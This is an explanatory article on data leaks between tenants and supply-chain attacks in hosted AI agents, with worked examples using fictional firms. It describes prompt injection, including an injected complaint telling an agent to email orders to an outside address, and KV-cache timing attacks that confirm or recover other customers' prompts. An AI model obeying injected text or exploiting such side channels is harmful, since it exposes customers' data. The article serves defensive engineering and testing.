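# Multi-tenant and supply-chain vulnerabilities in hosted AI agents

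## What a hosted AI agent is made of and who supplies it

A hosted AI agent is an AI agent that one company runs as an online service for other companies. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model receives a request, selects an action that a tool carries out, such as looking up a record or sending a message, and uses the result to select the next action, repeating this loop until the job is done. Companies rent such agents to answer customers, write software and search their own files.

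The provider is the company that sells the agent or the platform it runs on. A tenant is a customer organisation that shares the provider's systems with other customers. The provider also depends on suppliers, whose models, software, tools or services go into the product. Data can leak from one tenant to another through a system they share, and an attack on a supplier can reach the tenants who rely on it. Microsoft's *What are hosted agents?* uses "hosted agent" only for agents whose code the customer writes and Microsoft runs, but the wider sense also includes ready-made products such as a rented support assistant.

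### One request, from arrival to reply

Larkfield is a fictional retailer that sells lamps and furniture online. It rents a customer-support agent from Replywell, a provider with several thousand tenants that is also fictional. The agent can read Larkfield's order records and send email in Larkfield's name. A shopper writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for a partial refund.

The message goes to Replywell's application server, the program that receives requests for every tenant. The server must identify the message as Larkfield's and attach a tenant identifier to it. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a design guide from Amazon's cloud division, recommends putting the identifier in a signed token that travels with the request through every later part of the system. If a database receives the wrong identifier, or does not filter by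 it, it will return another company's records.

The next part is the harness, the loop that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this term in *Scaling Managed Agents*, a description of its own hosted service.) Before calling the model, the harness collects background. It takes Larkfield's returns policy from the retrieval store, a database that finds passages related to a question, and notes on the shopper's earlier conversations from the agent's memory. AWS divides such memory into five levels: knowledge common to all tenants, patterns for one type of agent, and information belonging to a single tenant, user or session. Where tenants share one memory system, the system files each tenant's notes under a name with that tenant's prefix, and access rules check the prefix to keep Larkfield's notes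 separate from a travel agency's.

The harness combines all this into one prompt and sends it to the model endpoint, the network address that receives prompts and returns the model's output. Replywell has no model of its own, so it pays a model company whose endpoint also serves many other customers. The company keeps a KV cache at the endpoint, which stores intermediate results and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text.

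The model returns a request to look up the order. The harness passes it along a tool connection to Larkfield's order system, which runs on servers that Larkfield controls. That system requires a credential, here an OAuth token, which lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Larkfield granted the token when it switched the agent on, and Replywell has stored it since then. In Anthropic's design, a separate proxy fetches the token from a vault when the call is made, so neither the model nor the harness handles it.

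To calculate the refund, the model writes a few lines of code, and the harness runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's code. AWS starts a small virtual machine for each session. Microsoft (2026) announced a similar arrangement in April, in which a hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) separates sessions. Replywell rents its sandboxes from a cloud company like these, and they run on physical computers that other tenants also use.

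Replywell sends the reply through an email-delivery company it has hired. The harness records every step in a session log, so Replywell's systems now hold another copy of the shopper's name, order and complaint.

### The standard that connects agents to tools

Replywell connects its agent to order systems and calendars through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of writing a separate connector for each one. The MCP project describes the protocol as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. An MCP server is a program that lists a tool's functions and accepts calls to them. The agent's side reads the list, gives the model the descriptions and forwards the model's calls to the server. The server's author may be Larkfield, the firm that sells the order software, or a stranger who published the code for free.

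MCP is now used widely enough that its weaknesses matter. Developers download its software development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The project is now part of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026).

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how servers keep track of callers. Under the previous version, a remote server could open a session with each client and issue an identifier that every later call had to carry. Now each call is independent and any copy of the server can answer it, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained when it published the release candidate. A server that needs continuity issues a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. This makes a large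 service simpler to run, but whoever writes the server has to check that a basket number belongs to the tenant presenting it.

The same revision adds a mark to lists of tools, and to other results that a client may store, showing whether they are safe to share across users. The maintainers also removed a function that listed running tasks, because without sessions they saw no safe way to limit the list to the right caller.

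### The companies behind a real support agent

Replywell is fictional, but Intercom is a real company that sells a support agent called Fin. It renamed itself Fin in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026) names the outside companies that may process personal data on its behalf, including fourteen for customers on the default American hosting. Amazon hosts and stores the data, PlanetScale provides database storage and caching, and Mailgun and Sparkpost deliver email. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all listed under AI processing.

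A single hosted agent may use more than one model. Intercom may use a mix of models for one product and can reach Anthropic's models either directly or through Amazon, according to Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' legal and security teams. Intercom offers no feature for removing personal data from a conversation before it goes to the model company, but its contracts forbid model companies from keeping the text or training on it.

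Suppliers have their own suppliers. OpenAI (2026) lists Cloudflare and Microsoft among the companies that process its customers' data. Both are also on Intercom's list, so a problem at either could reach an Intercom customer through Intercom's own use of that company or through OpenAI's. ITPro reports that Anthropic, which supplies models to Fin, is also a Fin customer.

Lists of this kind cover only companies that process personal data, so they leave out the developers of the free software packages in the agent's code. They also leave out the tools that customers connect themselves. Microsoft tells customers of its agent platform that they take on the risk of any non-Microsoft server or agent they attach.

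### Why providers pool tenants

A provider could give Larkfield its own copy of everything, but few do so at scale because of the cost. Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution* estimates that dedicated infrastructure for 100 tenants will probably cost 100 times as much as for one. A provider also has to size a dedicated system for its tenant's peak workload, as Microsoft points out elsewhere. Larkfield's agent is very busy in December and gets almost no use at four in the morning, so a dedicated system would often have idle capacity. On pooled servers, a travel agency with a summer rush can use the machines that Larkfield leaves idle.

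Updates are also simpler, since engineers change one system instead of thousands. But a bad change can affect every customer at once, whereas a provider with dedicated systems can update a few tenants first and check for problems before updating the rest.

Microsoft notes that when tenants share a deployment, the provider typically relies on application code and a tenant identifier in the database to keep them separate. Each point at which the system must stop one tenant from reading or affecting another is an isolation boundary. Many of these boundaries are separate machines, databases and access rights in a dedicated system, whereas in a pooled system many are checks that developers must remember to write into the code.

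Most real services fall between the extremes. AWS calls a dedicated system a silo and a shared one a pool. Its *Agent deployment models* describes providers that run both, with silos for tenants who have strict compliance or performance needs. A provider can also give each tenant its own database behind a shared application server. Routing determines which arrangement a tenant gets, and the agent works in much the same way under either, so Larkfield could not tell from the agent's answers which one it had bought.

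The term "dedicated" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which components are dedicated. In AWS's siloed design, each tenant gets its own agent runtime, tool gateway, memory and data stores, but not its own model. AWS recommends shared models as the starting point for most services. It also describes reserving model capacity for premium tenants, but this is a commitment about speed and does not by itself give a tenant a private model.

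### Sideways leaks and downward compromises

A cross-tenant leak occurs when one tenant learns or receives something that belongs to another, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the travel agency's agent might quote from Larkfield's supplier contracts because the retrieval store ignored the tenant identifier. Engineered Insight's *One Missing Predicate Away from a Breach* lists several ordinary causes, including a database query without its tenant filter and a stored reply sent to the wrong session. It says its author has seen or reviewed such failures in production, but it names no incidents.

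An upstream compromise is an attack on a supplier that reaches the supplier's customers through their trust in it. If an attacker alters the email tool that Replywell installs for its tenants, Larkfield receives the altered tool as a routine update from a company it pays.

The severity of either kind of vulnerability depends on which customers, data and actions a single compromise can reach. Fin handles over two million customer conversations a week, according to the company's own figures in Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services*. A flaw in a component shared by all those conversations can affect far more of them than a flaw in one tenant's settings.

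A single event can be both a cross-tenant leak and an upstream compromise. Suppose an attacker becomes a tenant of Replywell by opening a trial account, then finds a flaw that lets one tenant's agent read the vault holding every tenant's tokens. Taking Larkfield's token is a cross-tenant leak. The attacker then uses the token to copy Larkfield's order records. For Larkfield, this is an upstream compromise, because nobody broke into Larkfield and its order system accepted a token that Larkfield had authorised Replywell to use. Replywell must fix the isolation boundary, while Larkfield must cancel the token and find out what the attacker did with it.

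Ordinary account theft looks similar. If a thief tricks a Larkfield employee into giving up a password and signs in to Replywell's dashboard, the thief steals the Larkfield data that employee could see, but every isolation boundary has held and no supplier has been compromised. If the stolen password belongs to a Replywell engineer with access to all tenants, the theft becomes the first step in an upstream compromise.

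Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a shopper's complaint might include an instruction to email the last fifty orders to an outside address. If the agent obeys, Larkfield loses data, even though nothing crossed from one tenant to another and no supplier's product was altered. Injection is a way of steering an agent, and where the damage occurs depends on what the agent can access. An injected agent with access to a data store shared by all tenants may cause a cross-tenant leak. An injected coding agent at a software supplier may insert a change that later becomes an upstream compromise.

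Researchers make the same distinction. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, separates prompt injection from supply-chain attacks and sorts each attack by the mechanism that decides it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) shows why this matters in practice. A widely used industry list puts two real incidents under one heading: an MCP email tool that leaked messages by blind copy, and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let a project file run code. The defence against the email tool is to verify the components a company installs, whereas the Copilot flaw calls for limits on what the material an agent reads can trigger.

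### What agents change

Online software has had tenants and suppliers for decades, and an older support product could also have leaked Larkfield's orders. But that product would have run a fixed query for one order number, at a point in the code that an engineer could inspect.

An agent needs wider access because nobody knows in advance what a shopper will ask. Larkfield's token covers all orders at all times, regardless of who is writing. AWS warns against letting an agent act with a user's complete identity and permissions, because a compromised agent would then have all of that user's access in every connected system. It recommends exchanging the user's token at each step for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. This limits what a mistake can affect, but someone still has to decide how narrow each token should be when the steps of the job aren't known in advance.

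The agent also chooses those steps itself, so the same complaint may lead to a database lookup one day and a lookup, a script and two emails the next. Testing cannot cover every possible sequence of steps, which is a reason to put limits in the systems around the model as well as in its instructions.

A language model receives commands and data in one stream, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart, and engineers treat a failure to do so as a bug. Chu describes an intended order of authority, with the developer first, then the operator, the user, and last the surrounding environment of web pages, documents and tool results. Chu argues that this order breaks down in most agents because tool results usually return to the model without any mark of how far to trust them. Truong-Le and colleagues found that malicious text often takes effect some time after it is planted, so a line that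 enters the agent's memory in March may affect its behavior in June.

Anthropic ran into this combination in its own service. Its first design put the agent's credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach rather than just narrowing the tokens' permissions, the obvious remedy, because they did not want to assume limits on what an increasingly capable model could do with a narrow token. This stops an attacker from stealing a token but does less to prevent misuse within the session. A manipulated agent can still ask the proxy to send an email, and the proxy will send it unless another check intervenes, because the request comes from a session authorized to make it.

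## Keeping customers' data apart in application code

The proxy in Anthropic's design can apply a rule about Larkfield only if it can identify which requests come from Larkfield. The same is true of every database, cache and file store behind an agent. Tenant isolation requires every read made for a tenant to return only records that belong to that tenant or are shared by all tenants, and every write to label the stored data with that tenant's identity. A single read or write that doesn't meet this requirement can cause a leak.

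To keep customers' data apart, each request must carry a tenant identity that neither the user nor the agent can choose or alter. Each data store must also check that identity itself, because an earlier program may not have done so.

### Where the tenant's identity comes from

Suppose Replywell gives its agent a search tool with two arguments, the search text and the tenant's name. This will work in a demonstration, since the prompt tells the model that it is working for Larkfield. But a shopper's message could tell it to search as the travel agency, and the model might then put the wrong name in the call. In a safer design, the model supplies only the search text, and the harness adds the tenant from the signed token that arrived with the request. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group concerned with software identities, recommends taking the tenant from a signed claim and never from a request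 parameter.

A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents, a free kit for building agents, shows how an extra argument can defeat a restriction. The kit's web-request tool let operators list the hosts that could receive a particular credential. According to a bulletin from AWS (2026), the tool also let the model choose a proxy, the machine a request travels through. Text on a web page could therefore induce the agent to send the request through an attacker's machine. If the model supplied a tenant's name as an argument, an attacker could manipulate it in the same way.

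Conventional code can make the same mistake when no model is involved. Dify is an open-source platform for building agents, and its developers also run it as a cloud service for many tenants. One of its internal services separated tenants by an identifier in the address of each request, and relied on the program in front of it to supply the right one. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes a function in that program that accepted the identifier from the caller without requiring a login. The function exposed little of value, mostly performance data.

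They also found two worse faults in Dify. The first was in tracing, a feature that copies an application's messages to an outside monitoring service. The functions that set up tracing did not check which tenant owned the application. Anyone with a free account who could open the application as an ordinary user could have sent another company's conversations to their own monitoring service. The second was in a preview function that returned the first 3,000 characters of any tenant's document to anyone who had its identifier. The identifiers are too long and random to guess in practice, but they can turn up in places such as a browser's history. Dify completed its fixes in June 2026, six months after the first report.

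A signed identity also stops protecting an account once an attacker has a copy of it. In July 2026, the security company Sand Security disclosed WriteOut, a flaw in Writer, a platform large companies use to build agents. An attacker could create an agent in their own Writer account and send a link to its preview to someone at another company. If that person clicked the link while signed in, the attacker could take over their account. According to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security*, this gave the attacker access to private chats and documents, agents' configurations, connectors and credentials for language models. If the victim was an administrator, the attacker gained administrative control.

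The preview sensibly ran the outsider's code in a sandbox. But Writer's server also sent the preview the visitor's session cookie, the credential a browser uses to show that someone has signed in. openmatter reports in *Industry Updates* that this was the cause, and that Writer stopped sending the cookie and moved previews to an isolated origin, a separate web address whose pages the browser keeps apart from those of the main site. Tenant filters in Writer's database could not have prevented the attack, because a request with the victim's cookie looked like the victim's own, and the correct response was to return the victim's data.

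### Three places to enforce the boundary

The cheapest way to isolate tenants is in the application's own code. All tenants share one set of tables, each row has a column for its owner, and developers add a condition to every query so that it returns only the current tenant's rows. But someone will eventually write a query without the condition. NHI Mgmt Group points out that one endpoint or shared utility can leak data this way even when the login system has identified the tenant correctly. Providers can reduce the risk by requiring developers to access the tables through a shared function that adds the condition, although an engineer in a hurry can still bypass it.

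Row-level security moves the condition into the database. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, for example that a row's owner must equal the current tenant, and the database applies it to every query. If a developer forgets the condition in the application, the query still returns only the current tenant's rows. For this reason, documentdrivendx, a set of engineering guidelines, recommends row-level security as a second layer over shared tables. Policies can also cover writes, and PostgreSQL, a widely used database, allows separate rules for which rows a user may see and which they may change.

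According to PostgreSQL's documentation, administrators with full powers always bypass the policies, as do accounts with an attribute that exempts them. A table's owner also bypasses them unless the owner chooses otherwise. Many small applications sign in to the database with the same account that created the tables, so even perfectly written policies could have no effect on the application.

The database also depends on the application to identify the current tenant. Servers usually reuse a pool of open database connections. If the server marks a connection as Larkfield's and doesn't change the mark before using it for the travel agency's next request, the policy will return Larkfield's rows to the travel agency, even though it is working as designed.

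Separate databases remove the need to filter each query by customer, since a query sent to Larkfield's own database can find only Larkfield's rows. Dify, which companies can install on their own servers, is a rough example. Shani and Zaban note that in those installations the same flaws expose one user's data to another, but only within the company. The application could still connect to the wrong database, which could expose everything a tenant has stored there, whereas a missing filter in one query might expose a single table. Separation also protects less than it seems to if the application holds one password that opens every database.

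Cockroach Labs, a database vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, describes database isolation as one layer for limiting what a compromised agent can reach. It concedes that this layer alone would not have prevented the incidents it reviews, which seems right. An agent's data is also copied to search indexes, caches, memory and logs, where a policy on the original database table does not apply.

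### A document search over two tenants

The retrieval store is the copy that an agent uses most. It holds each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It turns each question into a vector in the same way and scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. The store returns the k passages with the highest scores.

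Suppose Larkfield and the travel agency share a store, and k is 2. A shopper who has ordered a made-to-measure sofa asks Larkfield's agent, "If I cancel, do I get my deposit back?" The following scores are invented for the example.

| Passage | Owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of deposits on cancelled holidays | Travel agency | 0.91 |
| Cancellation terms negotiated with a hotel chain | Travel agency | 0.88 |
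| Deposits on made-to-measure sofas | Larkfield | 0.84 |
| Cancelling after a change of flight | Travel agency | 0.81 |
| General returns policy | Larkfield | 0.72 |
| Choosing a bulb for a lamp | Larkfield | 0.31 |

Without a tenant filter, the store returns the top two rows, which are the travel agency's refund rules and its confidential terms with a hotel chain. The model receives both and may repeat either to the shopper. This can happen without an attack, because the travel agency's documents cover cancelled deposits more fully than a furniture shop's do.

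An engineer might try to fix this by filtering the results after the search. The search still returns only the top two results, and the application discards both because they belong to the travel agency. The sofa policy ranked third, so the model gets nothing. The agent will probably tell the shopper that it can't find a policy on deposits, or it may make one up.

Fetching more passages has limited benefit when there are many tenants. If Replywell has 4,000 tenants of equal size and their documents are mixed evenly across topics, a search that fetches 100 passages will find an average of 0.025 that belong to Larkfield. It would have to fetch 8,000 to find an average of two. These figures are pessimistic because a tenant's real questions resemble its own documents more than other tenants' documents, but the problem grows with every tenant that joins.

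Filtering after the search also leaves two smaller leaks. First, other tenants' passages pass through the application's memory, and perhaps its logs, before the filter removes them. Second, the number of passages left can hint at what other tenants have stored. If a search normally returns two passages but a search for a rival's unreleased product returns none, the searcher might guess that another tenant has documents about it.

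When the store enforces the filter itself, it ranks only Larkfield's three passages and returns the sofa policy and the general returns policy. If D is the whole collection and L is Larkfield's part of it, filtering after ranking gives top-k(D) ∩ L, while filtering inside the store gives top-k(L). Filtering after ranking can therefore return nothing even when L contains a good answer.

Row-level security can leave a vector search with too few results, because a policy determines which rows may be returned but not when the search applies it. Large vector stores rarely compare a question with every passage. Instead, they use an index to collect likely candidates quickly. If the index collects candidates from all tenants before the policy removes most of them, the search won't return another tenant's data, but it will return fewer results than requested. A separate index for each tenant avoids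 this but requires running thousands of indexes.

### Caches of finished answers

Calling a model costs money, so a provider may keep finished answers and reuse them. An ordinary cache returns a stored answer only when the new question is identical. Some caches also match similar questions, using the same kind of vectors as the document search. If the closest stored question scores above a threshold, the server returns its answer and never calls the model. (This is different from the KV cache, which can reveal something through response times alone.)

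A customer of the travel agency asks, "How do I get my deposit back?", and Replywell stores the agent's correct answer. Five minutes later, a Larkfield shopper asks, "Can I have my deposit back?" The two questions have a similarity score of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90, and the lookup doesn't check the tenant, so the shopper gets the travel agency's answer. *Tenant-aware Caching*, an article for software developers, explains that such faults get past other defences because a cache can return data before the application queries the database. Larkfield's row-level policies therefore never apply to this request, even if they are flawless.

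If the server checks the owner only after finding the closest match, it safely discards the travel agency's answer and calls the model. But the cache may also hold an answer from Larkfield's own agent, at 0.93, which the server missed because it looked only at the best match. In that case, Replywell pays for an unnecessary model call. With the filter inside the cache, the server searches only Larkfield's entries and finds that answer.

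A tenant filter is not enough for some questions. Two Larkfield shoppers may both type "Where is my order?", and the score will be 1 even though they share a tenant and need different answers. Replywell would have to label such answers with the individual shopper as well, or keep only answers that the agent produced without personal data.

The best-documented cache failure in an AI service led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023, because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the failure to an open-source library that connected the company's servers to Redis, a fast store for temporary data.

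The servers cached user information in Redis to avoid querying the main database each time, and all requests shared a pool of connections to Redis. Each request took a connection from the pool, sent its query, read the reply and returned the connection. If a request was cancelled after sending its query but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it was of the expected type and appeared valid even though it belonged to another user.

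The bug became visible when OpenAI changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, causing a spike in cancelled requests. The company found that, besides conversation titles, the bug might have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few subscribers' details actually reached someone else.

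Those were individual users, not tenant organisations, but a connection pool serving many companies could fail in the same way. Each request had asked for the right record, so a better filter on the request would not have helped. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that data returned from the cache matches the user who requested it. It praised the library's maintainers for their speed, although selfboot.cn (2023), an engineer's blog, describes a less smooth repair, with several attempted fixes.

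### What an agent remembers

Long-term memory resembles document search and can fail in the same ways. Suppose one person buys a lamp from Larkfield and a holiday from the travel agency, using the same email address for both. Replywell's memory system files notes under the email address alone. The travel agency's agent recently noted that she is paying in instalments because she lost her job and has moved her trip to May. A month earlier, Larkfield's agent noted her cracked lamp and refund.

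She writes to Larkfield, and its agent fetches the two most recent notes about her. With no tenant filter, it gets the notes about the lost job and the holiday. If Replywell filters the results afterwards, it removes both notes because neither belongs to Larkfield, and the agent asks her to explain the lamp again. If the memory store applies the filter first, the agent gets the two notes about the lamp.

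Unlike a document store, memory is something the agent keeps writing to, and its errors persist. If it stores a note about Larkfield under the travel agency's label, every later read can apply the filter correctly and still leak the note. The label should therefore come from the signed identity of the session in which the agent wrote the note, never from text the agent produced.

Summaries raise a harder problem. In AWS's scheme, tenants share some levels of memory. If a program builds those levels by summarizing tenants' own notes, it has to remove anything private, and filtering on a tenant column can't do this. For example, "Customers with cracked lamps usually accept a 20% refund" contains no name or order number, but it reveals Larkfield's negotiating position. A provider can avoid the problem by letting only its own staff write to the shared levels, and most support agents would probably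 lose little as a result.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that some people set up as one copy for a group to share, had a related fault on a smaller scale. Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-27004* records that, before a release in February 2026, its tools for listing and reading past sessions gave access to more sessions than some operators had intended, so one member of a group might have been able to see another's transcript. The record describes this as a configuration and visibility issue in settings where users do not all trust each other equally. The users shared one agent, so this was not a cross-tenant leak, but a hosted agent with similar session tools would need a tenant check in each of them.

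### Asana's MCP server

Asana sells project management software to companies that share one service. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT read and update a customer's projects. On 4 June it found that the server could have shown one company's data to users at another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice that customers received on 16 June. The possible exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects, and depended on each user's own permissions. Asana said that no attack had taken place, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug.

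According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana had more than 130,000 paying customers at the time. The 1,000 figure is best read as the number of companies whose data might have leaked, because Asana notified every customer with a user of the MCP server. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security newsletter, reports that the server came back online on 17 June and that Asana reset all connections, so each customer had to reconnect manually.

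Asana's notice attributes the exposure to "the bug in our code", but the company has not published details of the bug. It promised a full incident report, which UpGuard understood would be available to customers on request, but did not answer questions about the bug from Lyons (2025), a reporter at The Register. Adversa AI, a security vendor, has since claimed that one organisation's requests received cached results from another. This is possible, and would resemble the answer cache above, but it is conjecture, because Asana's notice does not mention a cache and a missing tenant condition in a query would fit the published facts equally well.

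The bug in Asana's new MCP server appears to have been present since launch, and it went unnoticed for nearly five weeks while paying companies used the server. Asana's disclosure concerns this server, not the website through which customers had long reached the same projects. An agent connection added to an old product is a new route to existing data, and it needs every check that the old route has.

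Agents also make this kind of leak harder for recipients to notice. An assistant may blend a stranger's task into a summary of the week's work, leaving out the unfamiliar company name that a person would see when opening the project on a website. Asana asked customers to review the data they had obtained through the server and delete anything that was not theirs, and TechRadar advised checking AI-generated summaries as well.

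### Testing with two tenants

A developer who tests a search function usually creates one company, adds some documents and checks that the right one comes back. With only one company in the database, a query returns the same results with or without a tenant filter, so the test passes even if the filter is missing. Sood, of the code-review company CodeAnt AI, argues that most security testing also misses isolation faults because nobody designed it with several tenants in mind. CodeAnt AI sells security testing, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

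The remedy is to test whether one tenant can read or change another's data. Replywell could create a second test company and plant a nonsense phrase, such as "copper walrus 7", in its documents, orders, files and memory. The test then runs every function as the first company and fails if the phrase comes back. It also tries to change the second company's records and to fetch them by identifier. A preview function like Dify's would fail this last check.

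Testing a cache requires the second company to ask its question before the first company asks a similar one. Testing for flaws like WriteOut requires a different setup, in which a user from one company opens an agent that the other company built, and the tester examines everything the agent's code receives.

When testing an agent for leaks, it is better to check the passages the store returned than the model's reply. The model might paraphrase or omit the planted phrase, and the test would then pass despite the leak. Checking the passages also avoids the problem that the model may call different tools each time.

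Tests also need to send requests directly to the server, bypassing the user interface. Amazon Quick is an AWS service for business analysis, and its administrators can block users from using chat agents. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) describes how Jason Kao, founder of Fog Security, blocked the feature for an entire account, signed in as an ordinary user and sent the prompt "Tell me about mangoes" directly to the server. The agent answered. AWS had enforced the restriction only in the user interface, so a tester who used only the menus would have missed the flaw. Kao observed no access from one customer's account to another's, and AWS rated the severity as "none", which Fog Security disputes. AWS finished fixing the flaw on 12 March 2026, eight days after the report.

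New functions are the most likely to lack a test. A provider can use a program that lists every function the server offers and blocks a release if any function lacks a two-tenant test. This would not guarantee that the tests are good, but it would stop a new MCP server from going live without them.

Even thorough tests will miss a fault like OpenAI's, which appeared only when cancellations coincided with other requests. A test can send many requests at once and cancel some of them, but exposing a rare fault takes many attempts. If a leak occurs independently in a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing at least one in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a leak that affects one request in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 requests, which a busy service may handle in a day.

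For this reason a provider also needs a check on live traffic, like the one OpenAI added, that compares the owner of each returned record with the user who made the request. The check works only while the record has a label naming its owner. Text loses that label when it enters a prompt, and the model's answer has none, so Replywell has to compare them before the harness passes anything to the model.

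## Timing leaks from shared model caches

Once the harness passes a prompt to the model company's shared endpoint, Replywell's filters and labels no longer apply. Each customer receives only the answer to its own prompt, but if the endpoint processes a rival's prompt faster by reusing work stored from Larkfield's prompts, the rival can learn something about Larkfield from how quickly the answer arrives.

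### How the KV cache saves work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 2,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, even if the rest of the prompts differ. The key-value (KV) cache stores these intermediate results.

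To find stored results quickly, a server divides each prompt into blocks. In vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, a block is 16 tokens long, as Sun and Xiao (2026) explain in *Where the Savings Go*. The server labels each block with a hash, a short value calculated from the block's contents. Different contents practically never produce the same hash. The calculation also includes the hash of the block before. If H is the hash function and B₀, B₁ and B₂ are a prompt's first three blocks, their labels are:

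h₀ = H(B₀), h₁ = H(h₀, B₁), h₂ = H(h₁, B₂)

The label h₂ therefore identifies all of the first 48 tokens, and not only the last 16 of them.

Suppose every prompt from Larkfield's agent begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and returns policy, followed by the shopper's message. For the first message of the day, the server processes the whole prompt and stores the results. When another shopper writes, the server works out the new prompt's labels in order and looks each one up. It finds the first 125 in the cache but not the 126th, so it starts processing at token 2,001.

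The position of a change in a prompt affects cache reuse more than its size does. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) notes that a change at token 1,990 leaves about 124 blocks reusable, while a change at token 5 leaves none. Larkfield would get almost no benefit from the cache if its prompt opened with the time of day.

Caching saves enough time to measure easily. With a 2,119-token opening, Addagada's test model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first token of its reply without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. With a 1,447-token opening, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Caching also saves customers money, since OpenAI charges 5% or 10% of the normal input price for tokens its recent models read from the cache. An agent resends its instructions and the growing conversation at every step of its loop, so the discount applies to much of what it sends.

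### What a fast reply reveals

Suppose all of a model company's customers share one cache, and a rival of Larkfield has obtained a document that is supposedly Larkfield's confidential agent instructions. The rival sends the document as a prompt and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that some customer has sent a text with the same opening within the period that the company keeps cached results, which can be anything from five minutes to 24 hours. The reply time doesn't identify the customer, but if only Larkfield could have written the document, the rival can infer that the customer was Larkfield.

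Researchers call the question of whether a particular text is in the cache a membership question. Whoever asks it must already have the text, but a positive answer can still be valuable. It can show that a leaked prompt is genuine, that a confidential template is in use, or that someone is processing a particular document (Sun, Cai and colleagues, *KeyPooling*, 2026).

Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker has to guess the text before using the cache to confirm it. Addagada calculates that a 16-token block drawn from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 10⁸³ possible contents. But many business prompts follow a template. If a prompt reads "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number, an attacker who knows the template has only 10⁸ possibilities to try. Checking whether someone recently looked up one particular account takes a single request.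 Larger blocks make recovery harder but don't prevent this check.

The best-known prompt recovery attack is PromptPeek, which Wu and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025. It targets servers that prioritize the request with the longest cached match. An attacker sends several guesses, uses the order of the replies to tell which one matched, and can recover a prompt one token at a time. The researchers demonstrated the attack on servers they controlled.

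### The Stanford audit

In September and October 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers (Gu, Li et al., 2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account, then sent one with the same first 95% from an "attacker" account and timed the reply. For comparison, they timed replies to fresh random prompts, which could not have been in any cache. If the two accounts did not share a cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution.

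The team collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if a gap at least that large would have a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching. To find how widely each cache was shared, they tested a single user, then two users in one organisation where the service allowed it, and finally users in different organisations.

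Researchers tested 17 providers and found caching at eight. Seven shared cached data across all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this sharing affected a model that turns text into vectors for document search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation, as its documentation stated, and so did Anthropic's. The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

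The strict threshold protected against false alarms, but the test could still miss caches. It did not detect the cache in DeepSeek's service, even though the service reported cache use in each reply. Some other services where the test found nothing may also have had caches.

Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts in practice. A single wrong token ends the match, and they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. Repeating a measurement did not help, because sending a guess caches it, so the next fast reply may result from the researcher's own request.

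In 2026, on one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The text carried 16 bits of information, enough to distinguish 65,536 possibilities. In their other tests, success depended on how precisely the service reported cache use, whether requests kept reaching the same machine, and how many requests the attacker could send. A provider might change any of these for reasons unrelated to security, so a customer cannot rely on them for protection.

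### Where providers now separate caches

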